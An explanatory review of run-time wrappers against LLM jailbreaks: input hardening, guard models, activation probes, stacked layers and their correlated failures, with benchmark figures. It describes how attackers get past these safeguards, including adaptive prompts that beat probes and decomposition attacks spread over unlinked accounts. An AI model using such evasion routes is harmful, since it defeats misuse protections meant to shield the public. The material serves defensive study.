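# Wrappers and layered pipelines against jailbreaks: the evidence that they catch misuse

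## What a wrapper is and how its success is measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. But users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded so that a model gives help it would otherwise refuse. A wrapper is anything a developer places around a model at run time to catch or prevent this misuse without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. It may be a sentence of extra instructions, a second model that checks the conversation, or several such parts in a row. Wrappers are one kind of misuse safeguard. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines these safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from an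 AI system.

Researchers were already testing simple wrappers, such as added safety reminders, in 2023, and a benchmark published in 2025 gave a new reason to study them. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) presented BELLS, a test of products that screen prompts for harm, and found that general-purpose models with a short, plain prompt screened better than the specialised products. They suggested that "simple scaffolding" around a model could significantly improve misuse detection, and added that the tradeoffs needed more research. They did not test any scaffolding in the paper, and the accompanying post of the same name reported only a preliminary trial on 100 prompts, in which a vote among three models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%, a gain of at most four prompts.

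In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and writes the hostile prompt, whereas in prompt injection someone else hides instructions in a document, web page or other material that the model processes for a usually innocent user.

### One request through a wrapped system

Suppose a user types a disguised request for instructions to make a nerve agent, and the developer has installed every kind of wrapper. Few real systems have them all, and the order varies. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from training to a final check on the answer, and puts the check on the prompt before any rewriting.

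Input hardening means that software rewrites or frames the user's message, or adds a safety reminder, before the model reads it. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) describe a simple version in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. The software puts markers around the message, and the developer's instructions tell the model to treat everything between the markers as data. The software also adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations directly after the message, so that the model reads it last before answering. It treats every message this way, without judging whether the request is harmful. The method works only as long as the model keeps following the added instruction. Because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of text, a cleverly written message can lead it to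 disregard those instructions.

The next step is an input check, in which a classifier or a second model decides whether the prompt is harmful. In some systems, the check also covers everything else the model is about to read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Claude Fable models also cover files, web search results and stored memory. Because an input check runs before the model answers, it can miss some disguised requests that become recognisable only once the model has begun to respond. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got such requests past the input classifier of an earlier Anthropic system.

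The model then answers or declines. Its own safety training still affects that choice, but so can the attacker's text, which is part of the input. An activation probe also runs at this stage. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it generates text.

An output check reviews the answer and can replace it with a refusal. In the system that Bayoumi and colleagues built, the model re-reads its own answer in a fresh context that contains only that answer and an instruction to look for harm. The attacker's message is left out, so it cannot directly influence the review. But some answers look harmless unless they are read together with the request, and Cunningham and colleagues found attackers who exploited this. They therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request that produced it.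 Their classifier assesses the prompt first, then reassesses the whole exchange as the answer grows, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Because the classifier also reads the attacker's text, the attacker could in principle use that text to influence its judgment.

If a check flags a problem, the system refuses or sends the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with many blocked requests to its Fable models. The block can come before the answer starts or partway through it.

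### From added sentences to trained classifiers

An added instruction is the simplest wrapper. It consists of a few sentences of text and needs neither a second model nor any training.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model asked in plain words whether a text is harmful, and it requires one more model call. The judge in BELLS was told in a few short sentences to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, without explanation. In self-review, which is slightly more involved, the protected model examines its own answer, so the system has to wait for the answer, take it out of the conversation and substitute a refusal if the verdict is bad. It also relies on the protected model's judgement, and Bayoumi and colleagues advise developers to measure self-review on the model they will deploy.

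Guard models and activation probes require training. A guard model is a language model that somebody has trained specifically to classify prompts or answers as harmful, as Meta did with Llama Guard. A company can download a finished guard model, so installing one may be easy, but its performance still depends on the examples in its training. A probe is far smaller and in one respect harder to obtain, since only someone with access to the model's internals can build it. In the linear form that Cunningham and colleagues use, the probe takes the activations a at a given token and computes

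p = σ(w · a + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. Training has to find w and b from exchanges that carry a label, harmful or harmless. The labels apply to whole exchanges while the probe must give a reading at every token, so during training the researchers average its scores over a sliding window. Without the averaging, a single stray reading could mark a harmless conversation as harmful.

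The 2025 conjecture was about the simple end of this range, where a developer writes prompts and calls existing models. Good results for guard models and probes suggest that their positions in the pipeline are useful places to check, but a plain prompt in the same position might not catch as much.

### Catching a prompt and preventing an answer

A detector's detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Both rates are needed to judge performance, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

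Two other terms describe the system as a whole. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. A false refusal is a harmless request that the system declines or blocks.

Good detection does not guarantee a low attack success rate. A flag prevents harm only if the system acts on it, and Mariaccia and colleagues found models that answered prompts that they classed as harmful when asked separately. A detector can also miss a harmful prompt without harm following, because the model refuses. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran attacks on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, with filters on both the prompt and the answer. Against one attack method, OpenAI's moderation filter let 57% of the harmful requests through at both points. Yet with no filter at all, the model gave a harmful answer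 to only 17% of those requests, so most of the requests the filter passed did not lead to harmful answers. They therefore argue that an attack has succeeded only if the prompt passes the first filter, the answer passes the second, and the answer is harmful.

Their figures also show how a detection rate can mislead. The same filter flagged only 11% of the answers, but that percentage is out of the answers to all harmful requests, including refusals, which contain nothing to flag.

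Missed prompts do more damage when other protections depend on the detector. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a version of their system that hardened only the prompts a classifier had marked as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful test prompts as safe, so these reached the model with no defence. They accounted for 73% of the successful attacks on that version. The researchers then removed the classifier and hardened every request, accepting that the drawbacks of hardening would now affect harmless requests too.

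An attack success rate also depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Bayoumi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is itself an instance of the harmful behaviour, so a reply that merely discusses the behaviour or argues against it counts as a failure. Cunningham and colleagues grade answers by their detail and count one as harmful if it earns at least half the score that an unprotected model's answer earns on the same criteria. Both teams use language models to grade the answers, and Luo and Han caution that such graders still make mistakes in both directions.

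A model can refuse harmless requests even without a wrapper, so false refusals need a baseline. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, written for developers, distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, although developers receive both as a "refusal". Bayoumi and colleagues counted refusals on XSTest, whose 250 safe questions are worded like harmful ones. Without a wrapper, their two models refused 9.6% and 8.0% of these questions. Only refusals beyond that level count against a wrapper, and even those overstate how often it would cause needless refusals in everyday use, because the XSTest questions were chosen as likely to provoke them. A wrapper can also make answers worse without blocking any. To detect this, Luo and Han use a model to compare the protected system's answers to ordinary questions with those of a reference model.

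### One try or many

A static test runs each prompt on a fixed list against the system once. An adaptive test lets the attacker revise and try again against the defence in place. The adaptive attacker benefits from the extra attempts and from whatever the failed ones reveal.

Allowing more attempts at each goal can raise the measured attack success rate. Suppose a wrapper stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that ten attempts at one goal all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so an attacker who tries each goal ten times reaches about 40% of them. From the same data, a researcher who averages over attempts would report a success rate of 5%, while one who counts a goal as lost once any attempt succeeds would report 40%. The definition above follows the second convention. In practice, attempts at the same goal are rarely independent, so the increase is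 smaller.

Luo and Han fix the number of tries for each class of attack. In one test, they repeatedly sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to six models. On average, the models gave at least one harmful answer to 23% of the requests with five tries each, and to 37% with 80 tries. Two attack success rates are therefore hard to compare unless both tests allowed the same number of tries.

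Attackers gain a further advantage when they can revise failed attempts. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a growing imbalance, in which the attacker learns from each failure while a fixed defence does not adapt. Its adaptive attacks defeated both of the fixed defences it tested, one of which was the guard model Llama Guard 3. A low attack success rate in a static test is therefore best read as a lower bound on the rate a determined attacker could achieve. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of an adaptive test that stops after ten attempts, since such an attacker may keep trying.

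People who test safeguards against weapons misuse often look instead for a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone who has one doesn't have to start over with each question.

### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Test sets often contain harmful and harmless prompts in similar numbers, but the proportions in live traffic may be very different. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

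| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests, but under 1% of its flags are right. The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision, and ignoring how rare the target is when judging a positive result is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to software that watches for computer break-ins, and concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such software more than the detection rate does. In Axelsson's example, with two break-ins a day among a million log records, a useful detector could raise a false alarm on only about one record in 100,000, and he doubted that anyone could achieve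 this.

The same holds for the detector in the table. If it caught all 100 harmful requests, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting its false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to nearly 9%. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500.

Experiments with less extreme proportions show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies prompt injection, but the same arithmetic applies. One of its detectors scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. Yet when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch four in five of them, the detector produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision was 11.7% when all the non-attacks were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were of a harder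 kind. A false-positive rate measured on easy harmless prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on live traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tested language models as monitors, assumed that 8% of cases were malicious and found no model that both missed few of them and raised reliable flags.

The harm done by a wrong flag depends on how the system responds to it. If every flag leads to a refusal, the detector in the table turns away one harmless request in a hundred. A commenter on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* objected that users find such refusals a terrible experience and would be annoyed even at 99% accuracy. A cascade avoids some of these refusals by running a light check on all traffic and passing only the suspicious cases to a check that uses more computing. A wrong flag at the first stage then uses some extra computing, and the user may never notice. This is why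 Cunningham and colleagues can let their first classifier flag generously. If a second check with the same error rates examined the 10,094 flagged requests, about 90 correct flags and 100 wrong ones would remain, provided the two checks made their mistakes independently.

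## What stacking layers can promise in theory, and whether layers fail together

In the cascade just described, the system blocks a request only if both checks flag it, so a harmful request gets through if either check misses it. Many layered defences instead let any one layer block a request. A harmful request then has to get past every layer, but a single wrong flag blocks a harmless one.

The usual argument for stacking layers, as stated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), is that if the layers fail independently, an attack's probability of success is the product of each layer's probability of missing it. Two layers that each miss 20% of harmful requests would together miss 4%, and three would miss 0.8%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only if the holes in all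 the slices line up.

Both versions of the argument depend on the layers failing on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) observe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that security researchers routinely recommend stacking but had not measured whether any pair of safeguards around a language model meets this condition. They set out to measure this for seven safeguards.

### The arithmetic of two layers

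Suppose two layers check the same harmful request. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the request gets past each of them, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the two layers always fail on the same requests. The probability that the request gets past both layers is

residual success = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product that independence would give. The second is the covariance of the two failures, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. For two layers that each miss 20% of harmful requests, the square root comes to 0.16, with these results:

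| Correlation ρ | Requests that get past both layers | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A correlated second layer can still be worth having, but it delivers less than the multiplication promises.

Layers that work in different ways can have correlated misses because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are plain, and neither layer misses them. The other half are well disguised, and each layer misses 40% of those, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 20% of all harmful requests, as before. Both miss 16% of the disguised requests, or 8% of all harmful ones, which is twice the 4% predicted by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. The correlation is 0.25, even though the only weakness the layers share is that both miss disguised requests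 more often.

False refusals add up when any layer can block a request. If two layers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests, the system refuses 10% minus the share that both flag. That leaves 9.75% if the wrong flags are independent, and 5% only if the layers flag exactly the same requests. Seven independent layers that each wrongly flag 1% would refuse 6.8%. Correlation between layers therefore reduces false refusals, but it also lets more harmful requests through.

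### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each layer separately and comparing which harmful goals the attacker reaches does not measure the ρ in the formula. The attacker ends up with a different prompt for each layer. Two layers might be open to the same 50 goals even though each would block every prompt that beat the other. With those prompts, the attacker would reach all 50 goals against either layer alone but none against both together.

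Measuring ρ requires running the same prompts through both layers. Even then, the whole stack can be stronger or weaker than tests of its parts suggest, because an attacker can search for prompts that get past all of it, and because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes the text that later layers receive.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured which goals an attacker can achieve despite each layer, which prompts get past both layers of a pair, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

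Two of their seven safeguards are filters, one that blocks prompts containing text to which the protected model assigns a low probability and one that looks for unusual tokens. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. Two probes read the protected model's activations, one halfway through the network and one nearer its start. An added system prompt encourages refusal. The last safeguard sends the model several slightly scrambled copies of the prompt, sorts the replies into refusals and answers, and returns one from the larger group. None of the seven is a prompted judge, the kind of wrapper that did well in BELLS.

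They placed these safeguards around Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small open models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. Both are far behind current models. An automated attacker tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours listed in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and could adapt its prompts to the safeguard in place. The researchers ran each attack three times from different random starts.

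### What each safeguard did alone

On Vicuna, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these attack success rates with one safeguard in place at a time:

| Safeguard | First attack method | Second attack method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Vote over scrambled copies | 65% | 19% |
| Low-probability filter | 72% | 24% |
| Probe, middle of the network | 73% | 21% |
| Unusual-token filter | 74% | 24% |
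| Probe, early in the network | 75% | 21% |
| Added system prompt | 75% | 7% |

Against the first attack method, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. The vote over scrambled copies reduced them slightly, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

The second method tried far fewer prompts, a median of 24 per goal against 720, which probably explains most of its lower success. The guard model hardly hindered it: it succeeded on 22% of attempts with no safeguard and 19% with the guard model, and the latter was six times the first method's rate. The added system prompt, which was useless against the first method, cut the second's success rate to 7%. That is a good result for a few sentences of text, although the same attack with more prompts might have overcome them. A developer who had tested with only the first method would have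 seen no reason to keep the system prompt.

Other safeguards were just as sensitive to the type of attack, including two that would have looked useful in a static test. The low-probability filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that reuses one fixed text, but none from the first adaptive method. The middle probe blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts, but none of the 300 prompts that the same method had adapted to it.

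### Whether the safeguards failed together

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which goals the first attack reached against each safeguard. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not clear evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because independent runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. That excess is too small to mean anything, since the three comparisons behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

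The safeguards tended to fail on the same goals, mostly because some goals were easy to reach on Vicuna and others hard, whatever the safeguard, as in the example of plain and disguised requests. When the researchers adjusted for how often attacks reached each goal with no defence, the average correlation among pairs without the guard model dropped from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment doesn't show that any particular pair shares a weakness or that any pair is independent.

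An automated grader had labelled the answers as harmful or not, sometimes inconsistently. One of the two researchers relabelled several hundred answers by hand, mostly the doubtful ones. With those labels, the level for the unprotected model was 0.594, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, at 0.11 or less. A safeguard that almost never fails cannot correlate strongly with one that usually does. With failure rates of 3% and 74%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.10, even if every goal that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the worse one. The low correlations therefore don't show that the guard model fails on different goals.

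Testing safeguards on shared prompts can mislead in a different way. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 adapted prompts through every safeguard and found that the low-probability filter and the early probe were perfectly correlated. Neither had blocked any prompts, so the answers were all Vicuna's own. The unusual-token filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786. For four of the seven safeguards, the correlation therefore mostly reflected that they blocked few or no prompts. The researchers recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts, which reveals this problem immediately.

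### The assembled stack

When the researchers used the first method to attack all seven safeguards as a stack, 2.3% of attempts on Vicuna got through. The guard model alone had let through 3.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This result showed little about the other six safeguards, so the researchers removed the guard model and attacked those six as a stack.

Multiplying the attacker's separate success rates against the six safeguards gives about 14%. Counting only the goals that the attacker reached against every one of the six when tested separately, which allows for overlap in their failures, gives 47%. The measured rate against all six together was 57%. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the rate by about seven percentage points. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger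 member alone.

Llama-2 refused far more readily, and the first attack method reached only 15% of goals with no safeguard. The six-layer stack let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the single-safeguard tests. The added system prompt alone let through 5.3%. With the guard model included, none of 300 attempts succeeded. The correlations for Llama-2 were too unstable to interpret, because comparing unprotected runs gave values from 0.17 to 0.50. Measuring correlations this way requires attacks that succeed fairly often, so it works best on weak defences.

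On both models, adding up the results of separate tests made the six-layer stack look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite earlier work in which researchers defeated an assembled safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

The stack also refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests predicted. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to its harmful ones. Vicuna refused 8% of these on its own, and between 8% and 39% with one safeguard added. For 60% of the prompts, at least one of the seven configurations refused, so the stack would have refused 60% if its layers did not affect one another. It actually refused 83%, including 23 prompts that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to safeguards that change what the model reads or how it answers. The system prompt and the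 scrambled copies together produced refusals that neither had produced alone.

On a second set, 400 prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused all but two prompts. Vicuna alone had refused 16%. Llama-2 with the full stack refused every harmless prompt in both sets, though without the stack it had already refused 50% of the first set and 88% of the second.

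These prompts are harder than everyday requests, but no company would ship a product that refused so many of them. The researchers had tried to keep wrong flags rare by setting the filters and probes to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The middle probe blocked 1.8% of that collection, but 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts. The exact figures are specific to this stack and these old models. The more general warning is that layers can interact in ways a developer won't see by testing each one alone.

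### Several judges on the same case

That experiment did not include prompted judges, but *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often they fail together. The setting was different because the judges reviewed actions that an AI agent proposed, such as commands that could delete a database, and no attacker adapted to the judges. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the system should have blocked. Four general-purpose chat models judged the actions, as did a list of 174 rules that search an action's text for fixed patterns.

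Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both. In fact 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43. The rule list missed 13.4% on its own, but pairing it with one of these judges worked much better than pairing the two judges. With that pair, 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

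Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates and P is the share of cases that all of them miss, the number n solves

gⁿ = P

For the two judges, 0.105ⁿ = 0.052, so n is about 1.3. By this measure, any two of the four judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule list with one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies helped little. When Yang paired a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the others, the pairs were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

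An action that a layer refers to a human reviewer counts as caught in the miss rates above but as missed in the ranges of equivalent layers. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if a human catches all 47 and 9.8% if no one reviews them.

A layer can be independent and still weak. The rule list missed 53% of a set of actions that its rules did not cover well. Yang also tested an extended version of the list, which missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions than the original. The extension added nothing to a stack of three judges, because every three-judge combination had already caught the actions it newly caught. Improving one layer's score may therefore not improve the stack.

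In scaffolding built from general-purpose models, adding a second prompted judge seems to help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. A check that works on a different principle may add more. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier because the two make partly different errors. Bayoumi and colleagues use one model to both answer and review, but they leave the attacker's message out of the review, which removes one obvious cause of shared failure. We can't tell from Yang's numbers how any of these combinations would fare against an attacker who looks for cases that every layer misses.

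### What theory rules out

Several papers prove that certain kinds of filter cannot be perfect, however many layers a developer adds. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can judge all of their inputs and outputs correctly. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real computers and texts of limited length. The theorem also gives no error rate, so a filter might be wrong about some programs and still catch nearly all the harmful requests that people actually send.

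Their next result covers texts of limited length. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and the filter on the answer doesn't know which way the user chose. Any innocent-looking answer might then be a rewritten harmful one, so the filter can reliably stop every answer from which the user could recover something harmful only by blocking everything. The proof needs a model that follows such instructions accurately. Models in 2023 often failed to do this, and current ones do much better. The proof also needs a filter that reads only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result no longer holds for a check that also reads the user's messages, which is a theoretical point in favour of exchange classifiers.

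Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, a standard idea from cryptography, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve. If such puzzles exist, there can be a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from harmless ones, because only the model runs long enough to uncover the hidden request. The assumption of a weaker filter is realistic, since guard models are usually far smaller than the models they protect, to save money and avoid delay.

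The theorem shows that such a model can exist, not that every model can be attacked this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments on existing guard models. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2, and between 66% and 88% did so after the researchers disguised them in various ways. For an attack to succeed, the protected model must still understand the disguised request and agree to answer it.

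Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, this time even for filters that use more computing than the model. The proof assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm while the system is running. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon will often be closer to that easy case, so this theorem is less worrying for the misuse that most concerns developers.

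These results don't rule out a filter about as powerful as the model, which the developer would have to pay to run, or one that reads the model's internals, as an activation probe does. Glukhov and colleagues also exclude methods based on internals from their proofs. But a filter can fail even if no impossibility theorem rules it out. The middle probe, for example, blocked none of the prompts adapted to it.

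Layers can also miss harm that a user splits over several requests. Glukhov and colleagues show that someone may be able to assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each permissible. Adding layers does not help if every layer checks one request at a time, because each request is harmless on its own. The user must know how to divide the task and combine the answers, and people without expertise may not.

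*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether splitting up a question can get around a model's refusal, using 50 difficult multiple-choice biology questions that leading models usually refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly. The rate rose to 51% when a much weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies. The weaker model alone did little better than guessing. Detectors that examined single prompts were worse at recognising these requests than ordinary jailbreaks, but defences that tracked each user's requests over time showed promise.

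Such tracking works only if the service can tell which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no defence based on the requests alone can both stop the attack and keep wrong refusals low if the attacker can spread requests over accounts the service cannot connect and can retry after a block. They conclude that an effective defence needs something more, such as reliable identification of users or a cost for opening new accounts.

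## Benchmarks with fixed prompts: BELLS and BELLS-O

The idea that simple scaffolding could improve misuse detection came from BELLS, a static test that Mariaccia and colleagues ran in January and February 2025. Newer models have since replaced the general models they tested, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 mostly newer systems and reached a more mixed conclusion. The best guard models now match the best general models at detecting plainly harmful requests, but general models detect jailbreaks better than the detectors sold for that purpose.

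### How BELLS scored detectors

BELLS sorts prompts by harm (benign, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak, which gives six groups. Each of the three direct groups has 330 prompts. The harmful direct prompts cover 11 categories, including fraud, hacking and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), with 30 prompts each. Mariaccia and colleagues turned direct prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks of three kinds: altered text, fictional or role-play framings, and prompts that an attacking model refined by trial and error.

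Six general models judged the prompts, with a short instruction to answer 1 or 0. Their competitors were five specialised products. The score combines three rates:

BELLS score = ¼·D₁ + ¼·D₂ + ½·(1 − F)

D₁ is the detection rate on harmful jailbreaks, D₂ the detection rate on direct harmful prompts, and F the false-positive rate on direct benign prompts. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.50, so 0.50 is the baseline for judging scores. The paper gives 0.66 for a detector that flags everything, but the formula doesn't produce that figure.

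The published results table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped. It lists LLM Guard, an open-source product, as detecting 79.9% of direct prompts and 0.2% of adversarial prompts (jailbreaks). But in a second table, which covers only direct prompts, LLM Guard catches almost none in any category. For Lakera Guard, a commercial product, the category rates in the second table average 66.5%, exactly the figure in the first table's adversarial column. Most of the other systems show the same pattern. The table below therefore switches the two headings. The scores don't change, because they weight both rates equally.

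| System | Direct harmful prompts detected | Harmful jailbreaks detected | False positives | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
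| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

All six general models rank above all five products, but the order in the middle of the table is uncertain because Mistral Large, Nvidia's NeMo and Lakera Guard are within 0.015 of one another, and the margins of error are between 0.034 and 0.075. NeMo also doesn't fit neatly in the specialised group. It is a prompted judge too, because it sends the prompt to a general model with a long set of instructions, though the model used in this test, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, is weaker.

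LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard detect the form of an attack, so they miss harmful questions that are asked directly. Mariaccia and colleagues still tested them on direct questions because, they argued, a misuse filter has to handle both these and attacks. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison for the general models on direct questions. It caught 63% of these questions on average across the categories, while the general models caught between 75% and 86%.

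The general models did best on direct CBRN prompts, where the stakes are highest. Each of the six caught all 30, whereas Lakera Guard caught 63% and LLM Guard none. The general models caught between 3% and 30% of prompts seeking "expert advice". The one-line question they were given did not define "harmful", and they probably applied a different definition from the benchmark's, which counts such requests as harmful.

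### Models that answer what they call harmful

The suggestion about scaffolding rested on a second finding, for which Mariaccia and colleagues compared how models classify a prompt with how they respond to it as an ordinary request. They call a mismatch between the two "metacognitive incoherence". In their abstract, they describe it as models responding to requests that they correctly identify as harmful, and report rates of up to 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over 50% for Mistral Large.

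The percentages, including Claude's 30%, are shares of all prompts in the test, including benign and borderline ones, according to the *BELLS Research Report* from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre behind the benchmark. They combine cases where the model labels a prompt harmful but answers it with cases where it labels a prompt benign but refuses or hedges. The 30% is therefore not the share of harmful requests that Claude answered.

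Suppose a developer blocks the answer to any prompt that the model itself calls harmful. For every 1,000 prompts in the test, this would block at most 300 of Claude's answers, and far fewer if most of the mismatches were refusals of prompts that Claude had called benign. The maximum for Mistral Large is somewhat above 500. Some of the blocked answers would have been harmless, since Mistral Large wrongly flagged about one in ten direct benign prompts.

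To know how much harm the wrapper would prevent, a developer needs its detection rate on the harmful requests that the model would answer. The rates in the table cover all harmful requests, and the difference can be large. Mistral Large flagged about 644 of every 1,000 harmful jailbreaks and missed 356. If it would answer 500 of the 1,000, and flagging and answering were unrelated, blocking the flagged requests would stop 322 harmful answers and leave 178. But if those 500 included all 356 that it missed, blocking would stop only 144.

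Because Mariaccia and colleagues inferred the gain without building the wrapper, their data cannot distinguish between these cases.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested something close to it on a newer model, Google's open Gemma-4-31B-IT. Karne prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, sent each version to Gemma eight times, and counted it as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

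Latent Guard, one of the monitors in the experiment, uses the protected model's activations to measure how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. Karne set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 44% of the indirect requests overall, including 66% of those that Gemma refused but only 24% of the 340 that Gemma answered. Even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, it would have missed half of the answered requests.

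Karne attributes this to the wording. A less explicit request produces a weaker harm signal inside the model, and both the refusal and the monitor depend on that signal. Latent Guard differs slightly from the wrapper that BELLS suggested because it doesn't ask the model to state a verdict. Asking for one might catch more, in a test or in production, but it would have the same problem if the model did not detect that the request was harmful.

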